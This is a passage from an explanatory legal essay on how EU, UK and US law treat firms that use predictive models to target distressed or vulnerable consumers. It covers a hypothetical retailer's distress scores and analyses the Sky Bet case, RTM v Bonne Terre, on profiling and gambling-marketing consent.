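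The best reply is in Article 9, which lists factors for courts to consider, including timing and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. In its 2021 guidance on the Directive, the Commission gives the example of a trader who detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and sends her emotional advertisements at that moment. The Commission considers that using such information could amount to undue influence. This guidance doesn't bind courts either, but it fits the retailer's case better than anything in the AI Act guidelines.

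The retailer will argue that it had only a model's score and knew of no misfortune. Internal documents could settle this. The argument is weak if the column is called "distress" and the marketing team was told in a slide that distressed customers buy more. If the developers trained the model only to predict purchases, as in the free-bet example, perhaps nobody knew that its scores reflected misfortune. A regulator could then use the Directive's general rule, which covers practices that fall short of professional diligence and materially distort the average consumer's behaviour. Ignorance may itself be a failure of diligence if the retailer never checked who received its emails.

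The law treats the average consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, a standard many people don't meet late at night. For practices aimed at a particular group, courts consider the average member of that group. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can affect even an average consumer's decisions, but it refused to treat a bank's joint offer of a loan and insurance as automatically unfair. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, asks legislators in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) to rewrite the definition to reflect that anyone can be vulnerable online.

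Under the Directive, a "transactional decision" includes much more than a purchase. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice held that even entering a shop counts. The regulator could therefore rely on the extra clicks as well as the 50 extra sales. If the midnight deadline is false, the regulator doesn't need to show any effect on decisions, because the Directive's blacklist bans false claims that an offer is available only for a very limited time.

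### Profiling and automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the scoring itself, whatever the firm does with the result, because using personal data to predict someone's behaviour or economic situation counts as profiling. The retailer needs a legal basis for the profiling, must process the data fairly and must tell customers what it is doing. Consent is one possible basis, and the outcome of the Sky Bet litigation depended on whether a gambler had validly given it.

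Under Article 21, anyone can object to the use of their data for direct marketing. The right is absolute, so the retailer can't weigh its own interests against the customer's. It must also stop the related profiling. This is the simplest remedy in any of these laws, and it requires no proof of manipulation or harm. But it protects only people who use it, and a customer who sees an ordinary discount email has no reason to suspect that a distress score prompted it.

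Health data get stronger protection, and the retailer would usually need explicit consent to use them. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal sensitive facts also count as sensitive. A score that predicts depression therefore probably qualifies, even if it comes from browsing hours, but a score that predicts debt doesn't, because financial trouble is not a protected category. The retailer's lawyers would therefore prefer to describe the model as predicting money problems, but that description brings it closer to the AI Act's ban.

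Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are based on explicit consent, necessary for a contract or authorised by law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing this article, so anyone who relies on its exact wording should check the text in force.

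SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a woman who had applied for a loan, and the bank refused her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the woman couldn't have found out how SCHUFA had reached the score, because the bank didn't know and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

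In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that he was entitled to an explanation, in terms he could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to his data. Giving him a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling him how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it has to show that part to a court or regulator, which then weighs both sides' interests.

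These rulings help someone refused a loan more than they help the retailer's customer. She got a discount, and most targeted advertising doesn't affect people as seriously as a refusal of credit. In their 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities recognised that advertising can have such serious effects when it uses knowledge of people's vulnerabilities. Their example is a person in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans and ends up deeper in debt. If the retailer's emails had a comparable effect, Article 22 could apply. A data broker that sold the retailer its distress scores might then also be responsible, by the reasoning in *SCHUFA*.

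If she wins that argument, she might be able to use *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* to get an explanation such as "You would not have received this offer if you had not visited the site three times after midnight." That would show the role of timing more clearly than a list of the model's features. The retailer would still choose which difference to mention, as the lender did in its refusal letter.

### Deceptive interfaces and feeds without profiling

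The Digital Services Act mostly regulates services that carry other people's content. A marketplace with independent sellers is an online platform under the Act, but a shop that sells only its own stock isn't. Article 25 bans platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their free and informed decisions. An interface can break this rule without causing harm, so it seems the easiest ban to apply.

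But Article 25 excludes practices covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR. Both cover an email timed using personal data to prompt a purchase, so even a marketplace that sent one would probably be judged under those laws instead. Article 25 matters more for designs without an obvious sale. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because users could buy a blue tick that suggested the company had verified their identity.

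The Act also requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer an option that isn't based on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court found Meta's option inadequate because Facebook and Instagram switched people back to the personalised feed when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to remember their choice, and Meta said it would appeal. On a large marketplace, the option would remove the distress score from shoppers' recommendations but not from the marketplace's emails.

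Platforms must not show advertisements based on profiling that uses health or other sensitive data, or use profiling to target advertisements at minors. Outsiders have trouble checking whether platforms comply. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that the Digital Services Act has not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' measures against harmful advertising work.

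### Where the Digital Fairness Act stands

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). It is not yet law, because Parliament and the Council of member states still have to agree on the text. This takes about 17 months on average, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after entry into force, so they would apply from around spring 2029 if negotiations take the average time.

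The draft Digital Fairness Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would keep the rules on undue influence and add a chapter of digital rules. The GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act would prevail over it in a conflict.

The EU Digital Fairness Act would affect the retailer in several ways. Article 5 would also count people as vulnerable if a serious misfortune or circumstance impairs their judgement (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. A lonely or grieving customer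 could then count as vulnerable if her condition was serious enough. Article 10 would ban manipulative interfaces for every trader, including shops that aren't platforms. Article 12 would extend the platform ban on advertising based on sensitive data to these shops.

The law does not include the rule that would have fitted the retailer best, a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerability. When the Commission consulted on the law in 2025, its concerns included advertisements that exploit personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states (Lewis Silkin, *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act*, 2025). The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment still contained the ban, but according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 does not.

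Article 13 mentions vulnerable adults, but it concerns prices. A trader could not use profiling to set a price that is reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is vulnerable. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) takes this to mean higher prices, in which case a discount would be allowed, but the wording might also cover a discount that draws someone into debt. Even then, if six in ten high-scoring customers are in distress, it is unclear whether the retailer knows with reasonable certainty that any one of them is. The retailer would not have to collect more data to find out.

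Industry and consumer groups both object to the proposal or its aims. *The Digital Fairness Act*, by the British trade association techUK, calls the reference to misfortune vague and says the Commission hasn't clarified what it covers. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued in the earlier consultation that existing law already deals with these harms. The retailer's case partly supports that argument, because a regulator could bring it today. But the regulator would still have to prove pressure, or a failure of diligence, from documents that only the retailer has.

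Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative design is a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement and of firms' advantages over users in power and information. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the proposal relies too much on users to protect themselves. For example, adults would get controls to turn off features such as autoplay and unprompted notifications, but the customers with the highest distress scores may be the least likely to look for them.

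The proposed Digital Fairness Act would strengthen enforcement in the biggest cases. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but only if the infringement harmed consumers in at least two thirds of member states that together have two thirds of the EU's population, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026). National authorities would still handle cases against a retailer that operates in three countries.

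### The United States

The United States has no general federal law against manipulation by AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A false midnight deadline would qualify. Failing to disclose the distress score is harder to challenge as deceptive, because the FTC would have to show that the omission misled people about the offer.

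To be unfair, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small loss for many people can be substantial, so the retailer's €28.8 million would count for more than it might under the AI Act. But under the same statement, emotional harm alone is not ordinarily substantial injury.

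The retailer's best defence is that anyone can ignore an email. The FTC could respond with the trial evidence that distressed customers find this harder, and could cite the policy statement, which refers to undue influence over highly susceptible buyers. But the statement's example is selling a fraudulent cure to cancer patients, which is very different from offering a discount on a coat. Individuals can't sue under Section 5, but many states have similar laws that let them.

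In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to hand over information about surveillance pricing, its term for using personal data to set individual prices. In January 2025 FTC staff reported initial findings that firms selling pricing tools could use data as detailed as a shopper's location or mouse movements, and that the firms they examined had at least 250 clients. The published examples were hypothetical, such as showing more expensive baby products to someone the system identifies as a new parent. The study is good evidence that the tools exist, but it doesn't establish how often shops exploit distress or how much customers lose.

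States have gone further on prices. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires most sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The retailer would probably have to put this notice beside a discount that only high-scoring customers get. If every customer gets the same discount once a month and the model picks only the day, the retailer could argue that the price isn't personal. Disclosure may not change much, since the political advertisements described earlier kept their advantage when people knew about the targeting.

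California's 2025 law on pricing algorithms targets competitors that use a shared algorithm to restrain trade, so a retailer acting alone on its own customers' distress would not break it. Legislators in several other states have proposed stricter rules on personalised pricing, so the retailer needs to check the law wherever its customers live.

### Whether the harm threshold is too high

The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised the first draft of the AI Act in 2021 because harm from manipulation can accumulate without any single event being serious enough to trigger the ban. The draft covered only physical and psychological harm. The final text is broader, but their point still applies to the retailer. BEUC estimates that unfair digital practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. That is less than €18 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million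 people, which few people would call significant harm. A regulator who had to prove harm one person at a time would miss most of the total.

One can also object in principle to requiring harm, because several of the accounts of manipulation described earlier don't require it. A customer may reasonably object to a retailer that waits until she is at her lowest to sell her a coat, even if she likes the coat.

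The main argument for the threshold is that ordinary advertising also changes decisions through mood and timing. Supermarkets promote chocolate late in the afternoon, when people are hungry, and charities appeal for money straight after disasters. Both cause spending that wouldn't otherwise happen, and some people regret it. If any distortion and any loss were enough to break the law, a regulator could threaten thousands of harmless campaigns with fines of up to 7% of turnover. Firms might then also give up useful personalisation, such as reminding a customer before her warranty runs out.

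The risk of banning ordinary advertising is a good reason to keep a high harm threshold in the AI Act, but a weaker reason to have one in every law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has worked without a significant-harm requirement for about two decades. It excludes ordinary advertising through other tests, which cover pressure, professional diligence and the effect on the average consumer.

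A narrower rule could ban firms from using a prediction of an individual's distress to decide what to sell them or when. A regulator could prove a breach from the model's inputs and the email logs, without measuring anyone's loss. The rule would not cover the supermarket, because it scores nobody. Legislators would have to decide how to treat models that find distressed people without a distress label, and exempt debt charities that use the same score to offer free advice.

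## The Sky Bet case: predicting a gambler's behaviour and relying on his consent

Sky Betting and Gaming is a British online gambling business whose sites include Sky Bet. From 2017 until about the end of 2018, it profiled a customer who was a problem gambler and sent him targeted offers. He later sued, and the courts call him RTM to protect his privacy. The case, *RTM v Bonne Terre*, shows in unusual detail how a firm used predictions about its customers. Two courts have disagreed about how to judge whether he consented to the marketing.

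Two companies run the business, one providing paid-for betting and gaming products and the other free-to-play games, according to SCL's *High Court rules on targeting advertising to “recovering online gambling addict”* (2025). The five-day High Court trial covered the marketing emails and how the firm selected RTM to receive them, according to 11KBW's *Significant Judgment on Consent in Data Protection/Privacy*. Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in RTM's favour in January 2025, but the Court of Appeal set her ruling aside on 21 April 2026.

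Lord Justice Warby (2026), in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd*, gave the lead judgment on appeal. It quotes much of Collins Rice's reasoning and shows which claims anyone has established:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The firm placed cookies on his devices, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing | Admitted |
| The firm built its customer profiles mainly from their transactions | The firm's evidence, on which the Court of Appeal relied |
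| Gambling problems impaired his decisions about gambling throughout the period | High Court finding |
| He opted in to marketing on 26 July 2017 | Disputed at trial; the Court of Appeal held that the judge should have found that he did |
| The firm had grounds to know that he was a problem gambler | No finding |
| His data revealed an addiction, so the stricter rules for sensitive data applied | Alleged, not decided |
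| The marketing made him gamble and lose more | Alleged, not decided |

### The labels and features

According to the evidence at trial, the firm kept about 500 continuously updated data points on each customer. It used them in propensity models, one of which predicted who would start betting during matches. Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* mentions other models that predicted whether a bingo customer would play side games, or flagged "abnormally high activity customers" so that the firm could improve the offers it made them.

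All these labels describe betting, so Pfau and Jung's ban on psychological labels would probably allow them. The model for betting during matches was meant to find people who would start betting this way if encouraged, but a propensity model can't distinguish them from people who would have started anyway. Distinguishing them requires an uplift model. An auditor would need the exact definition of each label and a list of the actions each score triggered.

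The high-activity flag is the most worrying of the three because unusually heavy betting could mean that a customer is rich and enjoys it, or that he has lost control. The firm could have used the same flag to check on a customer before sending him anything. An auditor would want to know how many flagged customers got better offers, how many got a welfare check, and whether anyone compared the two lists.

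The features came mainly from customers' transactions. The firm gave evidence that it used cookies, small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, to personalise its advertisements on other sites and on social media. RTM had complained about emails, phone calls and special offers, and Warby found no evidence that the firm used cookie data for those. If that is right, refusing cookies would have done little to protect him from the emails. A betting firm needs a record of each customer's bets to run his account, and such records can be proxies for compulsive gambling.

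The public accounts of the case don't show how well the 500 data points could identify problem gamblers. An auditor could find out with a confidential customer survey like the one described earlier. She should also ask whether activity in the free games affected the marketing of the paid ones.

### The feedback loop

The firm fed customers' responses to its campaigns back into the modelling. RTM's heavy gambling therefore led to more marketing, which Decision Marketing compares to a self-fulfilling prophecy. No court has decided whether the marketing in turn led to more gambling.

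To see why it matters, suppose a customer would stake $b_0$ pounds a week without any offers. The firm scales its offers to his stakes in the previous week, $b_t$, and the offers add $k$ times that amount to what he stakes next:

$$b_{t+1} = b_0 + k\,b_t$$

If $k$ is below 1, his weekly stakes settle at $b_0/(1-k)$. With $b_0 = £100$, that is about £143 if $k = 0.3$ and £250 if $k = 0.6$. If $k$ is 1 or more, his stakes keep rising until he runs out of money or something else stops him.

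After a few months, the firm's records would show a customer who stakes £143 a week. The records would look the same for a man who ignores the offers and would stake £143 without them. A model trained on these records would give both men the same score, although the offers lead the first man to stake an extra £43 a week and have no effect on the second.

### How much did the marketing change his betting?

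Stopping the offers for a random group of customers would distinguish the two cases. In the example, the first man's stakes would fall to £100 and the second man's would stay at £143. The published judgments and commentary contain no estimate of the offers' effect on stakes, either for customers in general or for RTM.

He activated his account in April 2017, but the firm sent him no direct marketing until 28 July. An auditor could make a rough comparison of his weekly deposits before and after that date. But he had probably switched on the marketing himself two days earlier, perhaps because he was already gambling more. The football season also starts in August, which would raise many customers' betting. He used other gambling companies as well, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *RTM (Respondent/Claimant) v Bonne Terre Limited and another (Appellants/Defendants)*, so an increase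 at one firm might be a switch from another. Only his bank statements would show his total spending.

If the firm kept a random holdout group for its campaigns, its records could help estimate how much the offers added to RTM's losses. Suppose customers with betting histories like his lost an average of £500 a month when they got offers and £400 when they didn't. The offers would then account for a fifth of the losses among customers who got them. RTM could have been more or less responsive than average, but an estimate based on similar customers over many months would be a reasonable starting point for compensation. Without a control group, the best evidence would be a log of each email, the score that prompted it, and his deposits in the following hours.

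### What he saw and what he clicked

Decision Marketing reported that the offers included bonuses, suggestions to try new products and reminders of how much he could have won but hadn't. The reminders are the easiest to object to. On Noggle's account, they could be manipulative if they led a customer to dwell on money he never had. An auditor would need to read the emails, because a bonus with clear terms is very different from one that a customer can withdraw only after betting repeatedly.

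RTM also saw several consent screens. When he activated his account, a banner told him that using the site meant agreeing to cookies, and he clicked "accept and close". On appeal, the firm conceded that its early methods of obtaining consent to cookies were inadequate. As evidence that he had consented to marketing, the firm had a spreadsheet entry showing that his preference changed on 26 July 2017, but no record of what he had clicked. RTM didn't remember opting in.

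In March 2018 the firm introduced a new process to prepare for the GDPR. Customers had to scroll through the terms and tick two boxes, then do the same with a privacy notice. Anyone already receiving marketing could opt out or "continue with my current preferences". The firm's records showed that RTM ticked all four boxes on 6 April and did not opt out of marketing. He remembered none of this, and said that if he had ticked anything, it was to make the material go away.

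Many people without a gambling problem would say the same. An auditor could test such a screen by asking new customers a few minutes later what they had agreed to. She could also show a randomly chosen group a version of the final question that required them to choose "yes" or "no" to marketing. If far fewer of them said yes, much of the original consent rate would be due to the wording.

### The High Court's reasoning

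British law requires consent for most cookies and marketing emails, and the firm also relied on consent to justify its marketing profiles. The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication" of a person's wishes. The firm has to prove on the balance of probabilities that it had consent. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* (2025) calls Collins Rice's judgment the first thorough exploration of consent in the data protection law of England and Wales.

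She identified three strands. The first was subjective consent, meaning what the person understood and wanted. She didn't require much of this, because someone can freely decide to skip a privacy notice and accept whatever it contains. The second was the autonomy of the decision to go ahead, which mattered more the less the person understood. The third was evidence. A ticked box makes a free choice more probable but doesn't prove one, since the person might have been confused or someone else might have ticked it.

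Collins Rice thought that the 2018 process gave the firm a reasonably robust basis for assuming that most customers had made a real choice, but she still had to decide whether RTM had. She accepted that he had clicked without thinking about cookies and knew little or nothing about how the firm modelled his behaviour. He wanted the marketing, perhaps even craved it. In her view, he experienced the consent screens as an obstacle to gambling, so agreeing to them was part of the compulsion.

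She concluded that his consent was not free enough, though she said the balance might be a fine one. The cookies and marketing were therefore unlawful. So was the profiling, which she called parasitic on them because it had no other purpose in his case. She meant that the profiling depended on them legally, though Decision Marketing's headline uses "parasitic" as if it were an insult.

Her reasoning is close to the idea of undue influence, because RTM's agreement could fail to count as valid consent even though he knew he was getting advertisements and nobody had tricked him. But she attributed his impaired choice to his gambling problem, and didn't find that the firm had pressured him. She accepted that even the best consent process would sometimes fail with customers like him.

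### The Court of Appeal's objective test

The Court of Appeal unanimously rejected this approach. In Warby's view, consent is something a person does, such as ticking a box, and a court should judge it objectively. A firm must show that the customer indicated agreement, and that the indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Whether each condition is met depends on the communications between the two sides and the general structure of their relationship. The customer's thoughts are irrelevant, as is any vulnerability that impaired his choice.

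He based this partly on the wording of the law and partly on decisions of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Planet49*, for example, an online lottery had used a pre-ticked box to get consent for cookies. The court rejected this because leaving a box ticked is passive. It also considered whether the lottery had given people enough information to understand the cookies, rather than what any particular player had understood.

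Warby's other main argument was practical. Under the High Court's test, a firm with an excellent consent process could still break the law because of an addiction it had no way of detecting. The same would apply to a shop that sells alcohol, or to any business whose customer ticked a box because a blackmailer told him to. He also thought the test was too vague, because it depended on the quality of consent but gave no way to measure it and no clear threshold.

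The gambling firm and the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, had proposed a compromise in which a customer's vulnerability could affect consent if the firm knew or ought to have known about it. RTM's lawyers didn't adopt this argument, and the court rejected it. Under it, judges would have had to examine the firm's state of mind as well as the customer's, and a firm might have had to prove that it had no reason to suspect a problem.

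The court also held that Collins Rice had treated the firm unfairly by deciding the case on a theory neither side had put forward. It overturned her ruling on profiling too, because that ruling depended on her mistaken view of consent. Profiling for marketing was not necessarily unlawful, though the court did not declare this firm's profiling lawful.

RTM has not finally lost. The April judgment left open whether his agreement met the objective test. Warby said the case had to go back to the High Court, where RTM's claims about unfairness and other data protection principles were still undecided. RTM then asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal, which it granted in part on 28 September 2026. The UK Supreme Court's case page, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists three issues: the nature of consent, when the Court of Appeal may decide a point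 without one side's submissions, and when it may send a case to a different judge. The page doesn't specify which of these the court will hear.

### Is consent a good safeguard?

The objective test has advantages besides convenience for business. A firm can test a consent screen on thousands of people and improve it, but it can't inspect each customer's motives. If it had to try, it might ask everyone about addiction and mental health before sending a newsletter, and it would then hold a list of its most vulnerable customers. The test can also be demanding, since Warby accepted that the risks of gambling and the kinds of people who gamble could require especially simple and clear language.

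But the test leaves a serious gap in protection for people like RTM, because those most at risk from gambling offers may be the keenest to get them. The betting firm in the earlier example has 1,000 compulsive gamblers among its 10,000 customers. If 80% of them opt in to marketing and 40% of the other customers do, the firm can email 800 compulsive gamblers and 3,600 other people. Compulsive gamblers then make up 18% of its mailing list, compared with 10% of its customers, before any model has chosen who gets the best bonuses. These figures are invented, but compulsive gamblers would be overrepresented on the list whenever craving made them more likely to opt in.

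Consent also comes too early, because a customer who ticks a box in April can't know what a model will infer from his bets in October. Pistilli and Trevelin raise a similar objection about the pregnant shopper. At most, the customer has agreed that the firm may use his data and send him offers. That doesn't make it acceptable to send him a bonus an hour after a heavy loss because he is then likely to try to win his money back.

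The older doctrine of undue influence handles an imbalance of power better in one respect, because it can require the stronger party to show that the other person decided freely. Under the Court of Appeal's approach, such an imbalance affects consent only if it is part of the general relationship, as it often is between an employer and its staff. Warby saw no clear imbalance between the gambling firm and its customers in general, so RTM's personal difficulties could not create one.

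The Court of Appeal's reading of "consent" is probably the better one, since the definition refers to an indication and a firm needs to know whether it has consent. On that reading, a ticked box is poor evidence that a system isn't manipulating anyone. A developer who has valid consent still needs to check whom the model selects and how the messages affect them.

### The fairness route

The GDPR requires firms to process data fairly even when they have consent. Warby suggested that processing might be unfair if a firm knew, or should have known, that a condition was overriding a customer's will or compromising his ability to choose. A court could then consider whether the firm had broken the Gambling Commission's codes for protecting vulnerable people. He also suggested that a customer's agreement might no longer be unambiguous if he tells the firm about such a condition.

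These remarks were not necessary to the decision, so they don't bind later courts, but Lewis Silkin (2026) thinks they may have made a new line of argument possible. The Information Commissioner's Office made a similar point when it updated its guidance on 4 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection Consent*, the regulator accepts that consent can be valid even if a firm knows about a person's vulnerability, but warns that using the data may still be unfair.

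RTM made different complaints about unfairness. He argued that the firm promised in its privacy notices to rely on consent it didn't have, and that the notices didn't make its purposes clear. So his case may not test the new argument unless the courts let him change his claim. At the trial, the firm's lawyer conceded that a gambling company can't use its own "legitimate interests" to justify marketing to someone it has grounds to know is a problem gambler.

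Proving what a firm should have known is difficult. Lee Gibson placed more than 30,000 bets with Betfair over ten years and lost nearly £1.5 million. In December 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld a finding that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known that he was a problem gambler (ReadWrite, *Court rejects punter's Betfair gambling losses appeal*). *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) describes another ruling, in the case of Luke Ashton, that narrows when a court can treat an operator as having known about a customer's disorder. Neither was a data protection case, and a court considering fairness might take a different view, particularly of a firm that models its customers closely.

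A knowledge test can also discourage firms from looking for harm, because screening customers for gambling problems creates evidence that the firm knew about them. A firm that only predicts who will accept a bonus can claim it didn't know. The words "should have known" are meant to prevent this, but they help only if judges expect a firm to look for harm with the same data it uses for marketing. The best evidence for a customer like RTM would be the firm's own scores from the weeks when it was emailing him. If the firm had used one model to flag him as a possible problem gambler and another to choose his next bonus, it would find it hard to argue that it had no reason to know.
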